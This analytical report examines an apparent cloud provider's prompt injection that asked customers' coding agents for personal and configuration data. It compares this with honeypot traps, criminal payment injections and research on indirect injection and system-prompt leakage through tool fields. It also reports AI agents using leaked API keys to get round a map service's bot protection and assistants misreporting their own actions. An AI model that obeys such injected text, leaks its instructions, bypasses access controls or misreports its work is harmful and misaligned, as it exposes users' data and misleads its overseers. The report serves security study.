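The server had no general way to verify the answers, so an abuser could have invented a plausible developer and project, or sent nothing. An honest agent that obeyed would have disclosed real information.

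Suppose a provider's filter flags 1,000 agents, 900 working for honest customers and 100 for abusers (the numbers are invented). The provider sends all of them the questionnaire, admits those whose answers look harmless and blocks the rest.

| Response (all numbers invented) | Honest customers' agents | Abusers' agents |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 270 | 10 |
| False but plausible answers | 0 | 60 |
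| No answer | 630 | 30 |
| Total | 900 | 100 |

The provider catches 10 abusers whose agents truthfully reveal what they are doing. It admits 330 agents, 270 belonging to honest customers and 60 to abusers whose agents lied. Abusers therefore make up 18% of the admitted group, compared with 10% of those originally flagged. Among the 660 silent agents, fewer than 5% belong to abusers. In this example, a plausible answer should make the provider more suspicious, but the provider treats it as a reason to admit the agent. It also collects personal data from 270 honest customers and cuts off another 630.

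The result depends on whether honest agents pass more often than abusers' agents do. In this example, 30% of the honest agents pass and 60% of the abusers' agents do. If the shares were 80% and 20% instead, the provider would admit 720 honest agents and 20 abusers' agents, so abusers' agents would make up less than 3% of the admitted group.

Both shares are likely to move in the wrong direction. AI companies train their models to refuse instructions that arrive in tool output, so honest agents should answer less often as that training improves. Abusers who have seen the questions can write a script that sends the same harmless answers every time. That would take very little effort, since ZengLeiPro and Kettle described the questions in public.

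A provider could check some of the answers. It can compare the reported public IP address with the one the connection comes from, and look up an instance ID if the agent runs on one of its own servers. It might also notice the same repository address in answers from several hundred accounts, which would suggest a single operator. But it learns nothing new from the first two checks, and it has no comparable way to verify the task, the rules or the tools, which are the most revealing items on the list.

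The method makes more sense as a way to gather intelligence on careless attackers than as a way to separate suspicious traffic from ordinary use. Someone who leaves an ordinary coding agent running overnight on stolen accounts may not have prepared it for questions, and the agent could reveal its real task and perhaps its owner's email address. The 10 abusers who answer truthfully in the invented example are attackers of this kind. A security team might think catching them is worthwhile, but honest customers bear most of the burden.

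If the company only wanted to know whether a language model was reading its replies, it could have asked the client to repeat a random word in its next request. An agent might comply, while a conventional script would ignore the instruction. This would still be prompt injection, but it would be far less intrusive because it would collect no information about the person at the computer.

### The case for the company

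Alibaba has good reason to worry about hostile agents. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Linked to Tencent Cloud Probed Alibaba's Amap, Researchers Say* that researchers tracked more than 2,600 attempts by AI agents against Alibaba's map service, Amap, from infrastructure linked to Tencent. A large cloud provider has to expect similar attempts on its own services and act before it knows who is behind them.

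ZengLeiPro's queries could also have looked like a break-in. An intruder who has stolen an access key doesn't know what it gives access to, so a natural first step is to list the account's storage, servers, databases and permissions. An agent that surveys its owner's resources makes many of the same calls. A provider that ignored an hour of these calls would face harsh criticism if they turned out to be part of a theft.

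Knowing what kind of client is calling would help with such decisions. The provider could allow a well-known coding agent more calls than an unknown program. If a faulty update made one agent repeat the same query endlessly for thousands of customers, staff could contact its maker instead of blocking each customer. And if many new accounts ran the same unusual agent, the provider would have reason to look at them together.

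These arguments support blocking or slowing the calls and asking for the agent's name, but they don't explain why the provider needed a Git email address. The promised header is also hard to defend. If an intruder had been using a stolen key, the intruder's agent could have regained access by filling in the form, and the account's owner would not have learned of it from the exchange.

### Other ways to slow or identify an agent

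Web standards already provide an error for clients that send requests too often, `429 Too Many Requests`. The server can add a `Retry-After` header that tells the client how long to wait. An agent understands this as easily as a person does, and it discloses nothing by complying. A determined abuser can get around a rate limit by spreading calls over many accounts and addresses, but the error was still the obvious first response to the problem the company described.

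If the provider suspects theft, it can suspend the access key, which blocks anyone using the key from any address. Suspension can also hurt the customer, because a shop's website or nightly backup may depend on the same key. Customers can limit that damage by giving each agent its own key with few permissions.

The most direct way to resolve the doubt would have been to message the account holder and ask whether an agent had permission to make these calls. The provider has the customer's contact details, and an intruder who has only the access key would not see the message. Replies may take hours, so the provider would probably combine the message with a temporary limit.

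According to Alibaba Cloud, newer versions of the CLI detect common agent environments and automatically turn on AI Mode, which includes an agent label. So the server could have answered version 3.3.4 with an ordinary request to update. The label is no more trustworthy than the questionnaire's answers, but it contains no information about the user's email address or project.

Some methods offer proof of identity. In OAuth, a common system for granting access, a person logs in and approves a particular application, and the service gives that application its own token. The provider can then tell which account approved the application, and can withdraw that token without disabling everything else. Alibaba Cloud already does this for some agents. Its *Proxy an OpenAPI MCP server with aliyun mcp-proxy* describes a small program that connects outside AI applications to the company's APIs. Users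 must complete the authorization by hand the first time they start the program.

Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, applies cryptographic signatures to automated visitors:

1. The operator of an agent creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. The agent's software signs parts of each request with the secret key, including the name of the site it is contacting and the time at which the signature expires.
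3. The server fetches the public key and checks the signature. If it is valid, the request came from someone who holds the secret key belonging to that domain.

Nobody can copy this identity the way they can copy a user-agent string, but it shows who operates the agent, not whether the agent behaves well. It also suits agents that run on their maker's servers better than a coding agent on a laptop, where the user or another program could copy the secret key. In ZengLeiPro's case, the request came from the CLI that the agent had started, not from the agent's own software. A separate access key for the agent would be more useful in that setup.

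Website owners have been looking for similar tools because of crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk. Cloudflare's *The next step for content creators in working with AI bots* (2025) describes an AI bot copying three years of a regional news site's archives within minutes. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, introduced controls for such crawlers and direct communication channels as an alternative to blocking them all. A cloud provider is in an easier position than that news site because it already has a contract with the account holder.

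### What Alibaba objected to in Claude Code

Five months earlier, Alibaba had responded strictly to a comparable practice. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) reports that the group classed Claude Code as high-risk software after discovering that Anthropic had used hidden code to track Chinese users.

*消息称阿里全面禁用Claude，禁令于7月10日正式生效* (李, 2026) gives the details. Developers who analyzed Claude Code found the check in versions from April 2026 onward. It read the computer's time zone and looked for the names of Chinese cloud and AI companies, Alibaba among them, in the user's proxy or API address. It then marked Chinese users by swapping punctuation characters in the system prompt. A member of the Claude Code team later acknowledged the measure and called it experimental.

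That check was also part of a dispute over abuse. In a 10 June letter to a US Senate committee, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28 million exchanges with Claude. It called the exchanges an attempt at distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Anthropic tightened its controls and closed many Chinese users' accounts, and Alibaba told its staff to remove Anthropic's products by 10 July.

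In its attestation request, Alibaba Cloud asked for much more data than Anthropic's check looked at, but it asked in readable text that an agent could reject. Anthropic's check ran in secret, and users had no chance to refuse it. Neither company asked the user first. Alibaba Group's ban on Claude Code makes it hard for Alibaba Cloud to argue that a security purpose is enough to justify collecting data from a customer's computer.

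### Data-protection law

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 covers information about an identified or identifiable person. On a plain reading, that includes a login name made from someone's real name, an email address, and often the address of a personal code repository. A list of tools normally isn't covered, though it may be a business secret. This reading is based on the legal texts, not on any ruling.

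Article 6 of the law requires that processing have a clear and reasonable purpose, relate directly to that purpose, and use the method that affects individuals least. It also limits collection to the minimum needed. Detecting abuse is a reasonable purpose, but the demand is hard to reconcile with the article's other requirements. A rate limit, a suspended key or a message to the customer would each have affected the individual less, and the company has not explained how a Git email address helps to detect abuse.

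Article 13 allows a company to process personal information on several grounds, including the person's consent, the needs of a contract with that person, and duties imposed by law. Alibaba Cloud could point to the contract, or to the duty of Chinese network operators to protect their systems against attacks. Both grounds require the processing to be necessary, so the problem under Article 6 arises again. Consent looks even weaker, because letting an agent run commands does not mean agreeing to give a cloud provider whatever the agent can find.

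Under Article 17, a company must inform people prominently and in clear language before it processes their information. It has to give its name and contact details, the purpose and method of processing, the kinds of information, how long it will keep the information, and how people can exercise their rights. An English text in an error message to an AI agent falls far short of these requirements, especially when the sender calls itself an "analysis proxy". The company explained the purpose on Weibo only afterwards. A company may also give notice through published privacy rules, so Alibaba Cloud could argue that it had already notified its customers this way, but those rules would have to mention the kinds of data demanded in the prompt.

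The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would matter if the company sent such prompts to customers in the EU. Neither press account places ZengLeiPro there. Article 5 of the GDPR requires lawful, fair and transparent processing, a specified purpose, and data "limited to what is necessary" for that purpose, and the company must be able to demonstrate that it complied. Unlike the Chinese law, the GDPR accepts a company's legitimate interests as a possible ground for processing data, which is more favorable to Alibaba Cloud. Its preamble recognizes network security as such an interest, but only for processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate. A separate EU directive on electronic communications generally requires consent before a service reads information stored on a user's device.

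If no agent ever sent the data, there may have been an attempt but no unlawful collection to punish. A regulator could check by asking Alibaba Cloud for the logs of the `/secure/` address. Neither The Hacker News nor Cornelißen reports that any authority has requested the logs or opened an investigation.

Chinese authorities have responded publicly to this kind of behavior before. In July the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's vulnerability database published a warning about a security "backdoor" in Claude Code, according to *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026), an editorial from the state-run *Global Times* on People's Daily Online. The editorial presented the case as a matter of national digital sovereignty, an argument that applies less readily to a Chinese provider. The lack of any reported action against Alibaba Cloud doesn't mean much, because Cornelißen's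 article appeared only five days after the company's statement.

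## Who else writes instructions to visiting AI agents?

Many website owners now write text for AI agents, and nearly all of it is harmless. They tell agents where to find a summary of the site, or how to get data without copying whole pages. Security researchers write to agents to catch or stop those that attack computers, and criminals do it to steal money. Alibaba Cloud's attestation request most resembles the researchers' traps, but Alibaba Cloud sent it to a customer using the official CLI rather than to an intruder.

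### Guidance on ordinary websites

The best counts rely on the archive of Common Crawl, an organization that regularly copies a large part of the public web for others to analyze. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) describes a search by the security company Signals Corps through 217 million web responses, a tenth of the September 2026 crawl. The company searched only the headers, which servers send with each page and browsers don't display. It found 7,959 sites that sent at least one header written for an AI system.

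Of these sites, 7,271 sent what Signals Corps calls a pointer, a header that tells the agent where to look next. Nearly all of these headers were named `x-llms-txt`, after `llms.txt`, a file that gives language models a short map of a site. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, about 1 in 265 of those that addressed AI, and 22 of the 30 were pranks.

A week later Signals Corps published a scan of the `llms.txt` files themselves. Among 113,457 sites it found two with injection attempts. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 files and counts four genuine injections. One was an instruction to the reader to become a catgirl, and another was a joke about poisoning crawler logs. A bug-bounty researcher had written the third as a clearly labeled test. The fourth was an instruction to the model to bark like a dog and fetch a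 second file from the author's site. With so few cases, the difference between the two rates means little. Both scans suggest that open injection is very rare in these files. Signals Corps sells protection for AI agents, so it had a commercial reason to find more.

Most of these files use wording from a few software companies. According to Common Crawl, 68% come from templates, and the website builder Wix alone accounts for 41%. Nearly half of the files mention the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, mostly because Wix inserts a line about it. In effect, Wix is telling agents to call a service instead of copying its customers' pages. These instructions are harmless, as is the AI Mode of Alibaba Cloud's CLI, which gives agents structured error messages.

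### Where guidance turns into injection

Signals Corps distinguished text that shows an agent where something is from text meant to give it orders. A header's name doesn't reliably show which kind it contains. The company's AI keywords also matched headers that weren't addressed to AI on another 1,709 sites, and Andrews writes that a detector relying on names alone would have wrongly flagged 910 of them.

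Common Crawl graded files on a finer scale. It counted 3,793 files with mild steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages, and 102 with promotional orders, such as to always recommend the owner's product or never mention competitors. Staff read all ten files that received the highest grade and found that six were false alarms, including an engineer's blog that quoted a model's control codes to explain them.

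This scale measures how closely a text resembles a classic injection, not how much it could hurt the user. Someone who asks an agent to compare two products has more to lose from an order to keep quiet about competitors than from an order to bark. A more useful test is whether the instruction serves the user's task. A pointer to a price list helps an agent that is looking for prices. The attestation request was an injection by either test. It looked helpful because it explained how to get past an error, but it ordered the agent to hand over data that the task didn't need.

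Some site owners write to agents to keep them away. Andrews mentions two sites that used protest headers such as `X-AI-Makes-Us-Dumber` to send strings named after Anthropic's test triggers, apparently to make Claude stop working on the page. A third site uses its error pages to warn off hacking agents. Such text works against the agent's task, but the user loses only the visit to the site.

### What a crawl of public pages misses

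None of these scans could have found the attestation request. Common Crawl's crawler visits public web addresses under its own name, not with the CLI's exact user-agent string, so it would have received an ordinary error even if it had requested the same address on the same night.

Servers that treat agents differently from other visitors are easy to find. Andrews counted 139 sites whose headers recorded whether they had classified the client as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified the crawler as one. Such sites could also send agents different text, so Signals Corps advises companies to check important sites with an agent's user-agent string.

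The wording of the attestation request would also have made it harder to find. Common Crawl searched for lists of typical phrases and describes its counts of abuse as lower bounds. The request was worded as a technical requirement, so a search for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions" could easily have missed its central sentence.

The low counts are good evidence about public pages but almost none about the errors that companies return to signed-in customers. James Kettle's copy of the same text came from a private bug-bounty target, where a crawl is also unlikely to find such text. To measure how common these requests are, someone would have to search the logs of many companies' agents for tool output that asks for local data.

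### Traps for attacking agents

Security teams have long used honeypots, which are decoy computers or services that attract attackers so the owner can study them. In late 2024 several groups of researchers added prompt injection to honeypots. Attackers had begun to use language models as agents, and an agent has to read a target's replies to choose its next step, so the target's owner can use those replies to influence it. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper about identifying the models and harnesses behind such attacks, traces the approach to two projects from that time.

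In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, wanted to find out how many attackers were already using AI agents. They set up deliberately vulnerable servers that anyone could try to log in to, at ten internet addresses in various countries, and gave some of the servers important-sounding domain names. They placed instructions to language models in the welcome message, the output of common commands and some of the files. A conventional attack program would ignore these instructions, but an AI agent or a curious person might follow them.

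In the test, the hidden text first asked the visitor to do something harmless that requires understanding, such as typing an unusual command. The server sent a question about the visitor's original instructions only if the visitor complied. The order mattered because, in trials with agents built on GPT-4o, attempts to redirect the agent succeeded more often than attempts to extract its system prompt. The researchers also measured response times to distinguish agents from people. Their own agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read and type.

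In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight, or about one in a million, may have come from AI agents. In one session the visitor obeyed the hidden text but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov think a person was probably typing. Another visitor answered at an agent's speed and followed the first instruction, but the researchers couldn't get its system prompt. The trial ended by January 2025, so it is weak evidence of how many attackers use agents now. It is still the closest precedent for the attestation request, since both were meant to get an agent to reveal what its owner had told it, although Alibaba Cloud skipped the harmless first stage and asked for everything at once.

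Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, went further and tried to stop the attacker. Their system, Mantis, runs decoy services beside the real ones on the same machine. One decoy is a file server that lets anyone log in without an account, and another is a web page with a deliberate SQL injection flaw. When an agent falls for a decoy, Mantis adds an instruction to the next reply, hidden from any person who looks at it. The defender can choose between two aims:

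- The "tarpit" draws the agent into endless pointless work, which keeps it from other targets and runs up its owner's computing bill.
- The "counterstrike" gets the agent to give the defender control of the computer it runs on.

Mantis worked in more than 95% of tests with OpenAI and Anthropic models that were current in 2024. A test counted as a success only if the attack failed and the defender achieved the chosen aim. The researchers ran the experiments on isolated machines because breaking into an attacker's computer raises legal and ethical problems.

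Mantis sends its instruction only after the agent has gained access to a decoy. Pasquini and colleagues give two reasons for waiting: someone who exploits a flaw in a decoy has shown hostile intent, and an agent that believes its attack is succeeding is easier to steer. The first reason is strong for the web page, since nobody breaks into a login form by accident, but weaker for the file server. Public file servers have traditionally allowed logins without an account, so a harmless agent collecting documents could set off the trap through normal use.

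Later systems made the traps harder to notice. According to *Say Shibboleth*, AgentSnare adds fake files and services during an attack, based on what the agent has done so far, and AgentTrap gives the agent a series of invented replies that build on one another. Neither identifies the model or harness behind the attack. BlackSea does, by planting files that run code on the attacker's computer. Defenders therefore have a use for the agent's name and model, two of the items Alibaba Cloud asked its customer's agent to provide.

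### The hidden mailbox in the Amap case

In October 2026, researchers who call themselves Swarmchasers used hidden text on agents that were working for a large company and probed Alibaba's map service, Amap, from infrastructure linked to Tencent. Reuters describes Swarmchasers as an AI-safety research group. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) sets out their findings. Some of the report's contributors use pseudonyms.

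The agents were active from 28 September to 8 October, and most of their questions were trivial, such as which zoo entrance people most often choose as their destination in Amap. Amap's bot protection hindered the agents, so they tried to get around it. They ran their own code on urlquery.net, a public service that opens suspicious web addresses for inspection. They also sent requests through translation sites, tried Alibaba's unreleased test systems, and used Amap access keys that other people had left in public code. Antipov (2026) writes in *ИИ-агенты Tencent начали искать входы в зоопарки, а закончили чужими API-ключами* that one company's key and security code returned real data about places.

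Most attempts failed, but some returned information through cached copies, including visitor figures for Chengdu Zoo. The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026), which carries the Reuters account, reports 2,818 recorded attempts and says the researchers found no breach of Amap's main safeguards.

The trap came about partly by accident. The researchers published a preliminary report at a hackathon on 4 October, while the agents were still running. They then noticed a message, in one of the online drop boxes where the agents had been leaving results, that seemed to show some agents had found the report. So the researchers added text to their page, hidden from human readers, offering a service that would fetch web data on request. The service was actually a mailbox that the researchers ran with the help of a Claude agent, and they used it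 to ask the agents about their tasks, surroundings and operator.

In one conversation on 7 October, the researchers asked an agent which model it was and whether it was in touch with other agents. About seven minutes later, it replied that it was an automated research agent and that its operator was checking how many entrance labels Amap showed for a tourist site. It did not name its model. The researchers then gave it the information it wanted and asked for details of its computer, including a list of running programs, with any passwords or keys removed. The agent thanked them and said it was in a restricted Tencent environment called "hysandbox", which reached the internet only through a proxy. It declined to describe the programs or the network, citing security.

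The agent thus withheld technical details of modest value but revealed the name of the company behind it. The researchers already had other evidence pointing to Tencent, such as a proxy whose name contained the same word, so the answer mainly confirmed their suspicion. Tencent acknowledged the activity on 16 October. According to The Straits Times, the company said that the agents had been part of an evaluation of other companies' models, that it had found no deliberate targeting of Amap, and that it was tightening its controls on network access. 韦 (2026) reports in *智能体试图绕过限制访问高德地图信息？* that Tencent also said the activity did not come from Tencent Cloud, although the researchers had traced the agents to that platform. Alibaba declined to comment.

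Tencent's statement also shows the limits of questioning an agent. The agent described its task accurately but left out that it was a test, which the agent may not have known. Some of the agents called themselves Claude, and Eicher and colleagues think they were probably mistaken. A provider that sends agents a questionnaire would face the same problem, because even an agent that answers honestly can give the wrong model name and can describe its task only as its instructions present it.

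Antipov reports that the researchers later admitted the deception to the agents and closed the service. Alibaba Cloud's demand was harsher in two ways. An agent could ignore the mailbox offer without losing anything, but Alibaba Cloud threatened to keep refusing service unless the agent complied with its attestation request. The researchers also gave the agent something new in return for its answers, whereas Alibaba Cloud offered only to restore the access its customer had an hour earlier.

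### Instructions written to steal

Criminals use the same method without any defensive purpose. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described a website that imitated the documentation of a software library for the programming language Python. Hidden text on the site told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 license key to fix an error, then guided them through a payment to the criminals' cryptocurrency wallet (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). The key was worthless. Zscaler tested its own agent on the site with 26 different models, and the agent made the payment when running on four of them, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini.

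The criminals' text and the attestation request both present an error as an obstacle that the agent can remove by handing something over. The criminals lied about who had written their fake documentation, whereas Alibaba Cloud's text came from the company's real domain. The criminals wanted money and Alibaba Cloud says it wanted to detect abuse, but the agent can't see either motive.

According to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), the Canadian AI company Cohere found that one of Alibaba's Qwen models, given an unrelated programming task, tried to send a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. The October 2026 report doesn't belong on the range described here because it concerned a model's behavior rather than a server's messages.

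### What justifies a trap

Few people would object to a trap that wastes the time of an agent breaking into a computer. The case for such a trap depends on three conditions: authorized visitors are unlikely to encounter it, it doesn't collect personal data, and it doesn't harm third parties. The table applies these conditions to the examples above.

| Text | Could an authorized visitor receive it? | Does it ask for personal data? | Could it harm third parties? |
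|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's honeypot | Hardly. The servers had no real users. | No, although a system prompt could contain some. | Unlikely. |
| Mantis, tarpit | Only one that uses a decoy, which is conceivable with the file server. | No. | Unlikely. |
| Mantis, counterstrike | As above. | It gives access to whatever is on the computer. | Yes, if the attacker works from a hijacked computer. |
| Swarmchasers' mailbox | Yes. Any agent that read the report could find the offer. | No, and it asked agents to leave out secrets. | Possibly, by exposing an operator's confidential task. |
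| Attestation request | Yes. A customer's agent received it. | Yes, including an email address and a login name. | Yes, for example a client whose repository it reveals. |

The first condition matters most because an honest person has no reason to log in to a server that offers nothing. The owner of a honeypot can therefore treat nearly every visitor as hostile without checking further. By contrast, almost everyone who calls Alibaba Cloud's API is a customer. A trap there will catch mostly innocent people unless the rule that triggers it is very accurate, and a rule based on a copyable label and a high number of calls is not accurate enough.

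Such mistakes are more serious when they involve personal data. If Mantis traps a harmless agent in a tarpit, the agent's owner loses some time and perhaps some money, and can stop the program. But once an agent has sent an email address or a confidential project description, the owner can't take it back.

A client whose name or project appears in the data may have no contract with Alibaba Cloud and may never have heard of the query. Even if the agent had asked the developer, the developer couldn't properly agree on the client's behalf.

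The Amap researchers don't meet every condition either. A journalist's assistant that summarized their report could also have read the hidden offer, but it had no need for map data and could have ignored the offer without losing anything. The bait appealed mainly to the agents the researchers were looking for, so the risk to innocent visitors was small. Alibaba Cloud used renewed access to the cloud as bait, which appealed to every customer who received the offer.

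### The defenders' reply

A cloud provider can answer that the first condition assumes it knows who is authorized. An intruder with a stolen access key sends correctly signed requests to the real API, just as the customer does. The intruder doesn't need to search for weak servers and may never touch a decoy. Attackers are also learning to avoid decoys. *Say Shibboleth* refers to work in which attacking agents skip computers they suspect are honeypots. On this view, a provider has to question suspicious clients on its real services, because decoys will catch only the less careful intruders.

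The reply also suggests a purpose for the personal questions that the company never stated. If a thief's agent answered truthfully, the email address and repository would belong to someone other than the account holder, and the mismatch could expose the theft. This is the best argument for asking, but a mismatch would also be common among honest customers, many of whom hire outside developers or use a private address for Git. A careful thief can also change the Git email address with one command.

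Instead, with the customer's agreement, a provider could add a decoy database that the stolen key can open, containing nothing that any real program needs. An honest agent listing the account's resources would see the database's name but have little reason to open it and copy the contents, while a thief looking for data to sell would have good reason to. Anyone who copied the data would have shown intent in the way that Mantis requires, and the provider wouldn't have had to ask for an email address.

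The attestation request described its sender as an "analysis proxy", didn't mention that Alibaba Cloud suspected abuse, and was addressed to the agent instead of the person who could have judged whether to answer. Defenders can also point out that an agent was free to refuse, but that would be a good defense only if the request had been open about who sent it and why. Alibaba Cloud could have identified itself in an honest error message, said that the calls looked automated, and told the agent to stop and ask its user to confirm them in the account's web console, which a thief with only the access key couldn't open.

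## Would an AI agent have obeyed?

Whether an agent would have obeyed depends mostly on which model it was running. Judging from related experiments, some leading models would probably have refused to send the full list in nearly every case, while others might have complied fairly often. Neither The Hacker News nor Cornelißen reports a test of how often different agents complied with the attestation request. ZengLeiPro's case doesn't show whether his agent would have complied, because he may have stopped it himself. According to Cornelißen, James Kettle advises developers to try such replies on their own harness, so some may have private results by now.

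Instead of complying in full or refusing, an agent could also have sent only its name and version, invented the other details, asked the user, or ignored the text and tried another command. The agent in the Amap case gave a partial answer, naming its operator but withholding technical details. Most experiments count one particular action as a success, so they would not count a partial answer, even one that disclosed the user's email address.

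### What made the text persuasive

The sender or return address often reveals that a message is fraudulent. Here both belonged to Alibaba Cloud, so a model that had learned to be wary of unfamiliar web addresses would not have seen any.

The text also blocked the agent's task and offered a way to continue. The fake documentation that demanded $3 for a license key did the same, and it fooled 4 of the 26 models in Zscaler's test. Sending a few details about a computer looks less serious than spending the user's money, so the attestation request might have worked better on some models.

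Nothing on the list looked like a secret in the usual sense, such as a password or an access key. People routinely include software versions and cloud region names in bug reports.

The position of the text may also have made an agent more likely to obey. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* that models often give more weight to instructions in a tool's output than to those in its description. One reason they give is that tool output usually comes at the end of the context window, just before the model chooses its next step.

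### What would have made an agent suspicious

The demand for the agent's rules and tools was the clearest warning sign. AI companies train their models to refuse requests for the system prompt, and Xie and colleagues found that simply asking for it failed with most of the coding agents they tested.

Other items, such as the address of the code repository, had nothing to do with the query. The "analysis proxy" also appeared only after an hour of normal replies, and a careful model might have treated this as suspicious.

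The agent could have stopped at several points because the list was long. Suppose that collecting and sending the data took six steps and that the model had a 90% chance of continuing at each (both numbers are invented). It would complete all six about 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). The true figure would be higher if the model decided whether to comply only once, at the start, or if it collected everything with a single command.

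Nobody can tell from the wording alone what the combined effect of these features would be. An experimenter could find out by changing one at a time, for instance by moving the return address to an unknown domain or dropping the demand for the agent's rules, and counting how often agents complied with each version. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) applies this kind of method to 14 models. For the attestation request, the most useful comparison would be between the full list and one that asked only for the agent's name and version. If models readily sent the short list but refused the full one, Alibaba Cloud's request would have failed because it asked for too much.

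### How often models follow injected instructions

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports two results that OpenAI published for its model GPT-6 Sol on 7 October. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its higher-ranking instructions but only 97.13% of indirect injections, so it failed about once in 10,000 direct attempts and about once in 35 indirect ones. The attestation request is an indirect injection.

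The 2.87% score is an average over a particular collection of attacks. Some may work almost every time and others never, so the score isn't the probability that GPT-6 Sol would obey Alibaba Cloud's text. It does show that a recent model from a leading company still follows some injected instructions, and that a model's near-perfect record against its own user's tricks is weak evidence of how it will respond to instructions in a web page or an error message.

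The security company Gray Swan ran a public contest in indirect injection, designed with the British and American government institutes that test AI (AISI and CAISI) and with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Contestants had to hijack an agent without its user noticing. They made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against every model. With so many attempts, even a model that failed very rarely would have failed at some point, so the success rates are more informative than the fact that every model failed. Contestants could also search for wording that worked on a particular model, whereas Alibaba Cloud sent a fixed text without knowing which model would read it.

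PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. These tasks are closer to an hour of cloud queries than a single chatbot question is. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor believes no other benchmark has successfully attacked. PromptArmor works in AI security and has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but its result suggests that the newest models remain vulnerable when the task is long and the attacker is skilled.

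Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a simpler test, in which consumer assistants did fairly well. A user pasted a link, and the assistant fetched a page that contained a hidden instruction. One of the twelve assistants obeyed, three warned the user, and most neither followed the instruction nor mentioned it. If coding agents behave the same way, some may have received the attestation request, ignored it and finished their work another way without their users knowing. The experimenters relied on server logs because assistants had misreported their own behavior in earlier tests. A developer who wants to know what an agent sent would likewise do better to check the record of its commands than to ask the agent.

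### Coding agents that copied their instructions into a form

The most sensitive part of Alibaba Cloud's demand was for the agent's own instructions, and the study by Xie and colleagues comes closest to testing that. They tested six coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. Another study, *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), lists API replies among the ways injected text can reach Cline.

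When a model calls a tool, it fills in labeled fields, such as the city name for a weather tool. Xie and colleagues connected each agent to their own tool, which had a field for the agent's system prompt, its hidden instructions. Many models that would refuse to give a user the prompt copied it into the field. The researchers suggest that training against such leaks has focused on what models write in conversation, leaving tool calls less protected.

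They tested this in two ways. First they built imitations of the six agents from system prompts that others had extracted and published, so that they could compare the results with those prompts. The text that models put into the form scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on average, depending on the agent, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Nine older methods all scored below 0.70.

The researchers then tested the real products, in 25 combinations of agent and model. The companies don't publish most of these system prompts, so the researchers pooled all the sentences that any method had extracted from a combination and calculated the share each method had found. A score of 100% therefore means that a method found everything the others did, which may be less than the whole prompt. The form gave the most complete result in 18 of the 25 combinations. No method extracted anything in five others,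 four of which used GPT-5. Older methods did better in the remaining two, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Xie and colleagues made ten attempts with each method and scored only the most productive one, so an agent that leaked its instructions once in ten attempts could get the same score as one that leaked them every time. The result of 18 out of 25 therefore doesn't mean that an agent has a 72% chance of giving up its instructions.

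The finding is relevant here because the attestation request was also a kind of form, which named the items the agent had to supply and presented them as a technical requirement. In the study, however, the field belonged to a tool already on the agent's list, so the model only had to fill it in. Alibaba Cloud's demand arrived in an error message, and the agent would first have had to write a new web request to carry the answers. That extra step would have given the model more opportunity to notice something odd. The models in this part of the study also date from 2025, and their successors may guard their tool calls better.

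### How newer versions fared

In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues tried to make the agents run a command that would download and start a program from the internet, when the user had asked only for a maze game. They split their instructions between their tool's description and its output. The attack worked much less often when they put everything in the description, which supports their view that text in tool output is especially influential.

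They later repeated the experiment with newer versions of five of the agents and with newer models. The results for two of Anthropic's models separate the effect of a new agent version from that of a new model.

| Agent | Older version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Newer version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Newer version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 10 of 10 attempts succeeded | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
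| Windsurf | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Cursor | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Code | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Cursor and Claude Code now show the model only the names of outside tools at first, so the misleading description no longer reached it, and the attack mostly failed even with the older Sonnet 4.5. Cline and Windsurf were as vulnerable as before with Sonnet 4.5, but Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused every time in both.

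Xie and colleagues conclude that the way an agent presents its tools is the decisive defense, and that the model's training helps but is not enough. In their own tests, the model mattered more than this suggests. A newer Claude model stopped the attack in Cline and Windsurf without the redesign. Other companies' models did less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed in all ten attempts in Cline, Windsurf and Trae, while GPT-5.5 obeyed in none to two of ten, depending on the agent.

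The model probably matters even more for a message like Alibaba Cloud's, because the redesign worked by keeping agents from starting a stranger's tool. ZengLeiPro's agent was already running the official CLI because its task required it, so the message reached the model in the ordinary way, without anyone having to lure the agent into running a tool.

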